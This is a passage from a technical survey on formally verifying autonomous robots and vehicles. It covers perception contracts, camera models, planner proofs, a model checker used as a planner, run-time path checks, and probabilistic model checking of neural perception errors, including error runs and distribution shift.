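One way around the missing definition is to specify how wrong the perception software may be while the controller still keeps the vehicle safe. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a function $M$ that assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment under consideration, the software's actual estimate lies in $M(x)$.
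- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe if its controller receives any estimates that $M$ permits.

The vehicle is safe if the image-processing software meets its contract and the controller can handle any error the contract permits. The contract limits only the error in the estimated position, so nobody has to describe a runway in pixels. Permitting larger errors makes the contract easier for the software to meet, but the controller may be unable to handle them.

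Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on the way down. A neural network finds known points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and heading. The researchers varied the ambient brightness and the angle of the sun. The algorithm learns from sample images how large the errors get in each state, then computes every position the aircraft could reach with errors of that size. If some of those positions lie outside the boxes, it divides up the starting positions, removes light conditions in which the estimates are poor, and tries again.

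After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a set of light conditions for which all reachable positions lay inside the boxes. The aircraft stayed inside the boxes in all 30 simulated landings under these conditions, but left them in 8 of 10 under the conditions the algorithm had removed. The search also showed that in near-normal ambient light, sun glare at certain angles made the runway too bright for the network to find its points, a danger the researchers had not expected.

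The correctness half is a computation about known equations of motion. The conformance half is a measurement. To be 99.9% confident that the true rate of conformance is at most one percentage point below the measured rate, Li and colleagues needed

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/0.001)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 34{,}500$$

samples. They took 40,000, and the contract contained 92.4% of the estimates. In the 30 test landings it contained 98.6%, which leaves about 14 estimates per landing outside it. The theorem requires every estimate to conform, so strictly speaking it does not cover a landing with even one such estimate. One of the 30 aircraft did leave the computed set of reachable positions, although it stayed inside the boxes. The measured rate also applies only if real flights have the same mix of conditions as the samples.

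A contract can also correct errors while the vehicle is moving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) invert the contract to compute which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of these. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned contract did not always contain the true state.

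### Models of the camera

The alternative is to include a model of the camera in the proof. Estornell and colleagues build a geometric model by dividing the scene into objects, marking each object's pixels, and specifying how the object shifts or turns in the image as the state changes. For a two-link arm whose first joint is between 45 and 50 degrees, the method computes a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, which a network verifier can then use as input. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds all the images a camera could take over a continuous range of positions in a Gaussian-splat scene, a three-dimensional reconstruction made of many small, soft-edged blobs.

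Geometric models assume that the scene contains only the modelled objects. Estornell and colleagues tested theirs on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where this assumption holds. In a real corridor, there may be a person who isn't in the model, and none of the images the model generates will show that person.

Geng and colleagues instead train a network to generate the camera image from the physical state, giving the most weight to pixels that affect the controller's commands. The generated images then replace the camera's, so a tool can analyse the whole loop. Earlier learned camera models also took random inputs to vary their images, and a verifier had to allow for every value of those inputs. Without these inputs, the bounds on how well the system satisfies its property were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower in four simulated tasks, including a car braking behind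 another vehicle.

In the pole-balancing task, the researchers divided the possible starting states into cells and tried to prove for each cell that the property always holds or always fails. Halving the cells along every dimension left 21.88% of the starting states undecided when time ran out. Halving them along the dimension that most changes the controller's commands reduced this to 8.18%.

All these proofs are about the loop with generated images. They apply to the real robot only if the generated images lead to the same commands as real ones, or to commands close enough for safety. Training makes the difference small on average but doesn't limit it for any particular state. The model also produces the same image every time the robot is in the same state, so it leaves out dirt on the lens and changes in the light.

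### Do AI-written proofs help?

AI systems wrote many machine-checked proofs in 2026, and they can also write verification tools. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, was built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions in the regular track, 56 fewer than the winner, with no incorrect results. As this kind of work gets easier, verification will probably achieve tighter bounds and handle larger networks and more detailed camera geometry. The correctness half of a perception contract should benefit too, since it is an ordinary mathematical statement.

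This does not supply the missing specification. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but nobody has written "the network detects every person" as a statement about pixels. AI models can draft candidate specifications. Zheng and colleagues recommend using them for this, but say the drafts need independent checks, including checks against the system's observed behaviour. A definition of "person" would therefore still have to be tested against images that people have labelled.

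A developer could instead take a larger and more accurate vision model as the standard and prove that the robot's small network always agrees with it. The competition's new specification format can express properties that involve several networks. But the larger model has no specification either, so the proof would show only that the small network matches it, including its mistakes. No proof can establish how bright the corridor will be or how dirty the lens will get, so someone has to measure those.

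## Why is path planning hard to model formally?

Unlike image processing, path planning can be specified in one sentence: the path must start at the robot, end at the goal and keep a minimum distance from every obstacle. What is hard to model is the program that computes the path and the continuous, changing world it must handle. Researchers have nevertheless verified planners, and one group uses a model checker as the planner.

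### Two planners, step by step

A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) starts as a single point, the robot's position, and grows by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a random point on the map.
2. Find the point of the tree nearest to it.
3. Go a fixed distance from there towards the random point.
4. If this short edge hits no obstacle, add it to the tree.

When a branch gets close enough to the goal, the planner follows it back to the root and returns it as the path. Suppose the robot is at (0, 0), edges are 1 metre long, and the first random point is (3, 4). The tree grows to (0.6, 0.8). If the next random point is (5, 0), the new branch starts from (0.6, 0.8), because that is slightly nearer to the point than the root is. The branch ends at about (1.58, 0.62).

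The Dynamic Window Approach, the local planner inside `move_base`, compares combinations of speed and turning rate that the robot can reach, without drawing random numbers. As Mitsch and colleagues describe it, the original algorithm scores a combination only if the robot could still stop before the nearest obstacle on the resulting curve. Suppose a robot drives at 0.6 metres per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and can change its speed by up to 0.1 metres per second before the next decision. It needs 25, 36 or 49 centimetres to stop from 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 metres per second. If the way straight ahead is free for 40 centimetres, the planner rejects 0.7 metres per second in that direction. It keeps all three speeds on a left-hand curve that is free for 2 metres.

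The random numbers an RRT draws hardly complicate a safety proof. The tree starts with no edges, and step 4 adds an edge only if it is free of obstacles. Every edge is therefore free of obstacles after any number of rounds, whichever points the generator drew, and so is the path, which consists of these edges. The proof requires a correct collision test but no probabilities.

### Finding a path eventually

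The best-known guarantee for an RRT is probabilistic completeness. If a path exists with some room to spare on either side, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr(\text{the planner finds a path within } n \text{ rounds}) = 1$$

Suppose the robot can get through a doorway only if at least one random point lands in a patch that covers 1% of the floor. The probability that $n$ points all miss the patch is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 points and 0.7% for 500, but never zero. A real planner has to stop eventually, and its failure may mean either that no path exists or that the points missed the patch.

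This is an "eventually" guarantee with probability 1, like the guarantee that the coin eventually lands heads. It covers whether the planner answers, but the safety of that answer depends on the collision test.

### Continuous motion, changing maps and large programs

A model checker that visits states one by one needs a finite number of them, but a robot's position, heading, speed and turning rate vary continuously. An engineer can round these values to a grid, but the number of states grows quickly. A room of 20 by 20 metres has 160,000 cells of 5 centimetres. With 72 headings, 20 speeds and 40 turning rates, that makes 9.2 billion states, while a simple state-by-state search can handle about a million. Adding one person who may stand in any cell raises the number to about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$. The grid also does not represent what the robot touches as it moves between cells.

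Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, in *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, respond by splitting the problem for a driverless wheel loader. In the static layer, the map is a grid with known obstacles and the path is a chain of straight segments. An exhaustive check is possible there, although this layer was still only a concept. The dynamic layer describes the loader's motion with differential equations:

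$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega$$

Here $\theta$ is the heading, $v$ the speed and $\omega$ the turning rate. This layer also contains moving obstacles, some of which appear during the analysis with a random position, speed and direction. Gu and colleagues accept that they can verify this layer only probabilistically. They use UPPAAL SMC, which simulates many random runs and estimates how likely a property is to hold within a time limit. The split makes the problem manageable, but the part they can check exhaustively leaves out the motion.

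The map causes a similar explosion. If each of the 160,000 cells is either free or occupied, there are $2^{160{,}000}$ possible maps, and the robot updates its map as new scans arrive. Testing the planner on one map is weak evidence of how it will behave on the next. The planner also relies on an estimate of the robot's position. If the robot is 10 centimetres to the left of that estimate, it can hit a door frame while following a path that is clear on the map.

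A proof about a planning algorithm does not rule out bugs in the code that implements it. Benjumea and colleagues point out that the C++ and Python packages from the ROS community often lack formal verification and may be opaque to the programmers who use them. Planner code can be verified, though. Mitsch and colleagues mention earlier work that used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that a C program implements the specification of the dynamic window algorithm. In that work, the program's effect on the robot's motion was argued only on paper.

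### A language for decisions

Path planning is also hard to model in Safe-ROS because the supervisor is an agent written in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention language whose programs AJPF can check. Such a language suits rules like "on coming to believe that an obstacle is too close, stop", but not a planner, which mostly does arithmetic. One round of the Dynamic Window Approach may simulate 800 curves and compare their scores, and expressing this as beliefs would require one for every coordinate and every score.

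Path planning would also be hard to model check, because executions of a program with many decimal coordinates rarely reach the same state. When two executions do, a search like AJPF's saves work by continuing from that state only once.

Benjumea and colleagues are therefore right that modelling path planning in Gwendolen is ineffective, which is a reason to choose another tool for the planner. KeYmaera, the prover that Mitsch and colleagues used, works directly with real numbers and differential equations.

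### A proof for the dynamic window algorithm

Mitsch and colleagues proved several versions of the algorithm safe, including the one described earlier that allows for location error. In the simplest version, the robot has the same choice between braking, staying put and accelerating along a new curve, but all obstacles are stationary and the robot must never hit them.

Two simplifications make the proof manageable. The model leaves out the scoring, because the proof shows that every candidate that reaches the scoring step is safe, so the choice among them doesn't affect safety. The model also replaces the map with a single obstacle point, chosen nondeterministically. Since the proof has to hold for any choice of point, it covers the nearest obstacle on every possible map without listing all $2^{160{,}000}$ maps, which would be infeasible.

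The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. With $d$ for the distance to the obstacle, $v$ for the speed and $b$ for the braking power, it is

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The right-hand side is the braking distance. Braking preserves the invariant because each metre driven shortens the remaining braking distance by a metre and $d$ by at most a metre. Accelerating is riskier. If the robot accelerates at $A$ for a full reaction time $\varepsilon$, it covers $v\varepsilon + A\varepsilon^2/2$ and then has the speed $v + A\varepsilon$, from which it must still be able to stop. So it may accelerate only if

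$$d > v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}$$

This is the earlier distance condition for a stationary obstacle and an exactly known position. The same bound holds for curved paths, since a robot that drives one metre along a curve ends up at most one metre from where it started.

For a robot at 1 metre per second with $A = b = 1$ metre per second squared and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, the required distance is about 60 centimetres. Brakes twice as strong reduce it to 33 centimetres. Mitsch and colleagues also use the formula to calculate speed limits. In a doorway where the nearest point of the frame is 25 centimetres away, the robot with the weaker brakes may drive at up to 0.61 metres per second. If obstacles can move at 1 metre per second, the limit falls to 0.12 metres per second.

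The proof assumes that the robot starts at rest, drives forwards along arcs, brakes with at least power $b$ and never takes longer than $\varepsilon$ to react. It treats the robot as a point, so obstacles on the map must be enlarged by the robot's size. KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. The researchers had to supply the invariants, and most of their other manual steps simplified arithmetic.

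The proof covers a model of the algorithm, not `move_base` itself. Mitsch and colleagues also deliberately changed the original algorithm, which assumes the robot can set its speed instantly. The proof still shows that neither continuous motion nor an unknown map makes it impossible to formally verify a planner. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on rules for self-driving cars, cites a formally verified motion planner for cars by Rizaldi, Immler, Schürmann and Althoff.

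Proving that the robot arrives takes stronger assumptions. An obstacle that may go anywhere can block one route, wait for the robot to plan another, and then block that one as well. Mitsch and colleagues therefore begin with an empty straight lane. There the robot provably stops inside the goal region if its deadline $T$ satisfies

$$T > \frac{V_g - v}{A} + \frac{D}{V_g} + \frac{V_g}{b} + \varepsilon$$

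where $D$ is the distance to the region and $V_g$ the speed at which the robot approaches it. The terms allow time to speed up, to drive there, to brake and to react. With $V_g$ at 0.5 metres per second and the other values as before, a robot that starts from rest 10 metres away needs a deadline of just over 21 seconds. For a crossing with other traffic, they had to assume that the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, since it could otherwise park in the middle.

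### A model checker that plans

In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) use a model checker to produce the plan while the robot drives, rather than to verify a planner. Speed had been the problem with this approach. According to *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, a previous system connected the model checker SPIN to a simulated car. SPIN checked the model in about 20 milliseconds, but compiling it took about three seconds.

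The new robot carries a small purpose-built checker on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. It drives straight ahead until its lidar detects an obstacle, then fills in a transition system with just 15 states, which represent where it could be after a few turns and straight stretches. Two labels matter. A state is "safe" if the robot has enough room there, and it is "horizon" if the lidar shows no obstacle ahead, so that the robot can go back to driving straight. The checker then tests the property

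$$\neg(\mathit{safe}\ \mathsf{U}\ (\mathit{safe} \land \mathit{horizon}))$$

The operator U means "until", so the formula is true if no route through safe states leads to open space. The robot gets a plan only if the formula is false, because the counterexample is then a safe route, such as "turn left, turn left again, drive on" in a dead end.

In a small test arena, the checker took this long:

| Steps in the plan | Plans | Mean time (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
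|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 6.64 | 14.09 |
| 3 | 32 | 7.66 | 12.15 |
| 4 | 18 | 11.49 | 21.61 |

The researchers had set a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The lidar delivers a scan about every 200 milliseconds, and even the slowest plan took only about a tenth of that time. The checker itself used about 3 kilobytes of memory.

Chandler and colleagues compared the planning robot with a simpler controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time. Each was run twice in the arena for five minutes. The simple controller had six collisions and spent 168 seconds stuck in a dead end, while the planning robot had no collisions and took 12 seconds to turn away from the dead end. In a separate dead-end test with 45 runs each, the simple controller had three collisions and the planning robot had none. That difference alone is weak evidence, because if both methods were equally likely to collide, all three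 collisions would fall on the simple controller about one time in eight.

Planning is fast because the model is so small. It requires the surroundings to stand still, and the robot avoids obstacles without heading for a goal or locating itself on a map. Chandler and colleagues add an informal proof that no obstacle enters a safety zone around the robot while it drives straight. The proof assumes that sideways error is negligible, although the robot veered strongly to the right in their pilot runs. The experiment shows that model checking can be fast and flexible enough for planning, but the safety argument depends on how well the model's 15 states match the robot's real movements.

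### Checking the path instead of the planner

An engineer can also leave the planner unverified and check each path before the robot follows it. Checking a path takes a little geometry, even when finding it took thousands of random points or a long search. Mitsch and colleagues note that their safety results extend to planners based on RRT or A* (another search algorithm) if a run-time check compares the planner's decisions with the proved conditions.

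Suppose a round robot with a radius of 30 centimetres may be up to 5 centimetres from its estimated position and stray up to another 5 from its path. The centre line of the path must stay more than 40 centimetres from every point on an obstacle. The planner proposes a path with two legs, from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (4, 1.5), with coordinates in metres. The map shows the corner of a cabinet at (1, 0.6) and a post at (3, 1).

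For a leg from $a$ to $c$ and an obstacle at $q$, the checker finds the nearest point of the leg, $a + t(c-a)$, where

$$t = \frac{(q-a)\cdot(c-a)}{|c-a|^2}$$

and it replaces $t$ by 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. For the second leg and the post, this gives $t = (1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1.5)/6.25 = 0.56$. The nearest point is (3.12, 0.84), which is 20 centimetres from the post. The four distances are:

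| Obstacle | First leg | Second leg |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet corner | 0.60 m | 1.17 m |
| Post | 1.41 m | 0.20 m |

The checker rejects the path because 0.20 is below 0.40. If the planner then proposes a path through (4, 0), the smallest distance on that path is 0.60 metres, and the checker accepts it.

The path checker is a loop over legs and obstacles, at most a few dozen lines long. Its specification is that it accepts a path only if every point on it is more than 40 centimetres from every obstacle on the map. A verifier such as Dafny can handle a program of this size, provided the proof allows for rounding. The proof is the same whether the path came from an RRT, a neural network or a person.

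Unlike a path, which contains all the information needed to check it against the map, an image label doesn't contain enough to check it against the world. To verify a network's label of "clear", a checker would have to know whether someone is standing there, which is what the network was supposed to find out. Benjumea and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger for image processing than for planning.

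The path check ignores speed, so the robot also needs a braking condition like the one Mitsch and colleagues proved. The check can't make a bad planner useful, because if every path fails, the robot never leaves its starting point. It also assumes the map is correct, so if the lidar missed the post, the checker would accept the first path.

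## Can the error probabilities be put into the model?

AJPF can't handle probabilities, but other model checkers can. The two best known are PRISM and Storm. With either one, an engineer can put a network's error rates into the model and calculate how likely the robot is to fail. Finding error rates that still hold when the robot is at work is much harder than doing the calculation.

### From steps to equations

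A Markov chain consists of a set $S$ of states and a table $P$, where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of going from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Each row of the table sums to 1. For example, each time a robot tries to drive onto its charging station, it might succeed with probability 0.80, fail harmlessly and have to try again with probability 0.15, and collide with probability 0.05. This chain has three states, Docking, Docked and Collision, and the robot never leaves the last two.

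Let $x_s$ be the probability of ever reaching Collision from state $s$. Then $x_{Docked} = 0$, $x_{Collision} = 1$, and

$$x_{Docking} = 0.80 \cdot 0 + 0.15\,x_{Docking} + 0.05 \cdot 1$$

which gives $x_{Docking} = 0.05/0.85 \approx 0.059$. The middle term covers all the later attempts, however many there are. A larger chain has one such equation for each state:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

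Target states have the value 1, and states that cannot reach the target have the value 0. As *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains, Storm computes the probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, while a simulation estimates it from sample runs. The difference matters for rare events, since a one-in-a-million collision would occur only about once in a million simulated runs.

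The user can set how much numerical error to allow. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a children's board game with about 22,500 states. Storm calculates the best possible chance of winning as 0.631 at its default precision of one in a million, and as 0.582 when the precision is loosened to 0.1.

A Markov decision process extends a Markov chain by offering one or more actions in each state, each with its own row of probabilities. Suppose the docking robot can also approach slowly, which succeeds with probability 0.50, needs another attempt with probability 0.49 and ends in a collision with probability 0.01. If it always approaches slowly, the chance of a collision is 0.01/0.51, or about 2.0%. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and fixing one turns the process back into a Markov chain. The tools compute the highest and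 lowest probability over all policies, here 5.9% and 2.0%. An engineer who can program the choices can use the policy that gives the lowest probability, but if a passer-by makes them, only the highest is a safe assumption.

Properties for these models are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Where computation tree logic has "for all futures" or "for some future", PCTL has a bound on the probability. The formula

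$$\mathsf{P}_{<0.1}\,(\mathsf{F}\ \mathit{collision})$$

is true in Docking, because 5.9% is below 10%. With a bound of 0.05 it would be false. The operator can also carry a deadline, so $\mathsf{F}^{\le 10}$ means "within ten steps". PRISM and Storm also accept $\mathsf{P}_{=?}$, which is not strictly part of the logic and returns the probability itself.

These methods work on large systems. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention Bluetooth models with more than $10^{10}$ states. They also mention mobile robots in offices and care homes that repeatedly used Markov decision processes to plan their tasks as their maps changed.

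### A table instead of a camera and a network

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced both the camera and the network in the model with a table of error rates. The size of the table depends on the number of possible outputs, so it stays small even if the network has many parameters.

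They divided the taxiway into five strips. The centre strip extends 1.6 metres to either side of the line, and the two strips beyond it on each side end at 4.8 and 8 metres. The heading is straight, left or right. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its answers. For the heading, this gave the following confusion matrix, with the resulting probabilities in brackets:

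| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

Each probability is a count divided by its row total, for example 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, so this mistake has a probability of zero in the model, but the data are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14% (at 95% confidence).

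At each step, the model draws an estimated strip and an estimated heading from the tables. The controller uses them to choose whether to go straight, turn left or turn right, and the aircraft moves. The two properties are the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the line) and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees from the line, which makes it hard to manoeuvre. Both cover a limited number of steps, with the aircraft starting on the line and heading straight.

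The probabilities for two moves can be calculated by hand. On the first move, the controller turns right with probability 0.266, mostly because the network recognises the centre strip but mistakes the straight heading for a left one (0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256). The aircraft is now one strip to the right and heading right, and another right turn would take it past 35 degrees. The controller orders one with probability 0.037, nearly always because the network places the aircraft in the centre strip, heading left (0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036). The probability of both right turns is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.98%. The equivalent failure on the left adds almost nothing. The controller would order a second left turn only if the network mistook the left heading for a right one, which never happened in the test images, or if it placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the line (0.1%) and also mistook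 its heading for straight (4.3%). PRISM does this kind of calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

The researchers also added a run-time check. From a separate set of 5,554 images, they extracted rules about the values inside the network that indicate a bad estimate. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check, and on these the share of correct headings rises from 70% to 76%. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. The check lowers the probability of both errors. For the shortest runs in which each error can happen, the published model gives:

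| Error | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Turned more than 35 degrees within two moves | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Left the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |

No airport would accept the risk in either column, but the calculation shows that more than 99% of the risk of leaving the taxiway in three moves is on the right-hand side. The developers should therefore collect more images of aircraft heading right.

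All these probabilities depend on estimated entries, and small errors in the entries can change them greatly. In the board game of Volk and colleagues, changing the chance of each face of the die by up to 1/36 can move the best chance of winning from 0.63 to anywhere between 0.43 and 0.80. To account for estimation error, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn their counts into confidence intervals for the final probabilities, at levels from 95% to 99%. FACT could handle at most three moves within two hours, and only after they had removed every transition that never occurred in the data, including the suspicious zero.

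*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a later design in which the perception software indicates uncertainty by returning a set of possible states instead of one. A shield limits which actions the agent may take. The agent can still choose among the remaining actions, so the model is a Markov decision process. Each of its states pairs the true state with a reported set, so the taxiway's 15 combinations of strip and heading would become 15 × 2¹⁵ = 491,520 states.

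### Separate tables for light and dark

TaxiNet gets far fewer headings right in dark images than in bright ones, and a single table for all images does not show this difference. In dark images taken when the aircraft was on the line and heading straight, the network's output was "on the line, heading left" 621 times and correct only 499 times.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues built one Markov chain for each kind of light. A scenario is a stretch of 20 steps in one of them. PRISM summarises it as a vector $b$, which contains the probability of an error from each starting state, and a matrix $A$, which contains the probabilities of ending the stretch in each of the other states. If $x$ is the distribution over starting states, the probability of an error in two successive stretches is

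$$x \cdot b_1 + x A_1 b_2$$

The second term covers aircraft that survive the first stretch and fail in the second. The researchers need to compute each summary only once and can then combine them in any order. For an aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%, the worst-case results are:

| Light in the two stretches | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
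| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled in one table | 0.307 |

The pooled result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one.

Watson and colleagues also give a bound for when nobody knows the order of light and dark in advance. They look for a condition on the aircraft's possible positions with two features: if it holds at the start of a stretch, the risk in that stretch is at most $\varepsilon$, and it holds again for the aircraft that survive. The chance of surviving $k$ stretches is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, so the probability of an error is at most

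$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For any mixture of light and dark, Watson and colleagues found such a condition with $\varepsilon = 0.306$, which allows an error probability of up to 84% after five stretches. For bright light alone, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ works, and the bound after ten stretches is 9.6%. They say that their high error probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt", because the models are coarse versions of the real systems.

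### Calculating before there is anything to measure

Engineers can also do such a calculation before they have chosen a sensor. In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that shines ultraviolet light on strawberry plants at night to control mildew. The light harms human eyes, and the danger is greatest when someone approaches from the side while the robot is changing rows. The model contains a person, the robot and its detection system. The robot pauses if it detects the person in the green zone (more than 7 metres away) or the yellow zone (3 to 7 metres). The researchers count an injury as soon as the person gets within 3 metres while the robot is changing rows.

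The researchers compared three detectors. The best one detects a person with probability 0.99 in either zone, the normal one with probability 0.7 in the yellow zone and 0.4 in the green, and the third doesn't work at all. In the PRISM analysis, the normal detector reduces the risk of injury by a factor of about 10 and the best one by about 100. The larger reduction would meet a stricter level of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Making people more aware of the danger also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

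The researchers assumed these detection rates rather than measuring them, and they also assumed the chance that a person walks closer. A manufacturer can use the result to estimate the value of a better detector and to set a target for testing a real one, but the result does not show that any existing robot is safe.

### Errors that come in runs

In the three-frame example, a miss rate of 1% gives a collision chance of one in a million only if misses are independent. Suppose instead that they all have the same cause. The network misses glass doors in every frame and never misses anything else, and the obstacle is a glass door in one approach out of a hundred. The network still misses in 1% of frames, but the collision chance is now one in a hundred. A robot that makes a thousand approaches a day would hit something ten times a day instead of once every thousand days.

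Real networks are probably somewhere in between. If $r$ is the chance that a miss follows a miss, the collision chance is $0.01 \times r^2$:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Collision chance per approach |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 400 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

All four networks have the same confusion matrix, because the matrix counts single images and ignores their order. An engineer can measure a 1% miss rate with a few thousand images, but the remaining factor of 10,000 in "one in a million" comes entirely from assuming that misses are independent.

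There is good evidence that errors come in runs. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) found that software counting a group of people on video became less accurate as they walked into a dark area and the light around them fell. In *PRISM* (2026), a test environment for simulated robots that is unrelated to the model checker of the same name, a real vision model's errors tended to cluster on the objects a task depended on, such as the refrigerator when the robot had to fill a container. Deleting detections at random did not reproduce this clustering.

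Runs of errors can also matter more than the error rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a self-driving car following another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle more often prevented collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. Above that, the length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect than the detection rate. *The missing link* (2021) describes a similar danger at a junction, where repeated errors in locating an oncoming car can produce a wrong estimate of its speed and lead to a hazardous left turn. The paper therefore requires a separate argument connecting error rates for single frames to the probability of a dangerous sequence.

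The TaxiNet model draws errors independently at every step. It also draws the position error and the heading error separately, although one blurred image could make both estimates wrong. The analysis of the run-time check also assumes that images are independent, which makes the chance of ten failed checks in a row $0.179^{10}$, or about one in 30 million. But if a dirty lens causes the first failure, the next nine images will probably fail too.

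A Markov chain can represent such runs if its states include the cause of the errors. Adding "glass door" or "ordinary obstacle" to each state of the three-frame model gives the correct collision chance of 1%. Watson and colleagues do this for light by keeping it fixed for 20 steps at a time, but their model still draws errors independently within each 20-step stretch. Their pooled model in effect draws the light again at every step. The engineer has to know the causes in advance, or at least record whole drives instead of shuffled images and measure how long the runs of errors last.

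### When the robot leaves the test set behind

Even a table that handles runs correctly describes only the conditions under which the images were collected. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume these conditions never change, and describe relaxing this assumption as a challenging task for future research.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to detect such a change before the robot starts work. They replace each probability in the table with a confidence interval, and the model checker uses the worst values within the intervals. They then collect new data where the robot will operate and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals.

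In one simulation, a robot had to reach a point using noisy estimates of where that point was. The model guaranteed success with a probability of at least 58%, and the robot succeeded in every trial. When Peper and colleagues added a constant error to the estimates, success fell to 50.5% at the smallest shift they tested and to 2.5% at the largest. The calculated chance that the old model still applied was between 65% and 78% without a shift and zero in all ten shifted cases. The method therefore detects changes that greatly reduce the robot's success rate. Whether it can detect milder ones is unknown, because they left out smaller shifts that they could not classify with confidence. Their model also draws the surroundings afresh at each step, so it does not solve the problem of runs of errors.

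Conditions can also change after the robot has started work. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) studies how to detect that a running system no longer behaves like its Markov chain. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), Zhao, Robu and colleagues update the chain during an underwater robot's mission and check it again, so that the robot can abort if the risk becomes too high.

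A simple update can be too slow to reflect a change in the error rate. Suppose engineers expect a miss rate of 1% and give this expectation the weight of 1,000 frames. If the network then misses in 20 of the next 100 frames, the new estimate is (10 + 20)/1,100, or 2.7%, although the current rate is about 20%. Zhao and colleagues use a range of prior expectations instead of one, and their method gives a wider range of estimates when new data conflict with those expectations. In obstacle detection, the misses themselves are hard to count because a robot usually has no record of the obstacles it overlooks. Counting misses requires a second sensor or a person who checks the recordings.

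### Comparing designs and certifying them

These numbers are most useful for comparisons. Watson and colleagues also modelled a small race car that navigates by lidar. Under similar starting conditions, its probability of failure is up to 6.9% on a loop of four right turns and 33.8% on a loop of four left turns. The exact values may be wrong, but a gap this large is a good reason to work on left turns first. A comparison can still mislead if the model treats errors as independent and runs of errors affect one design more than the other.

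If such a model's table assigns three misses in a row a nonzero probability, the model cannot show that the robot never collides. It can at most show that a collision is very unlikely, and very small probabilities are hard to support with data. Zhao and colleagues note that the probability of a catastrophic failure may be between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, too low to estimate from any feasible amount of testing. If such a failure occurs, engineers normally change the robot, which makes the old data obsolete.

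If $n$ independent trials pass without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. An engineer who does not assume that misses are independent would therefore need about three million approaches without a collision to confirm that the chance of collision is below one in a million per approach. At a thousand approaches a day, this would take more than eight years, and the software and conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

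## How can a verified supervisor keep a robot safe when its other parts are unverified?

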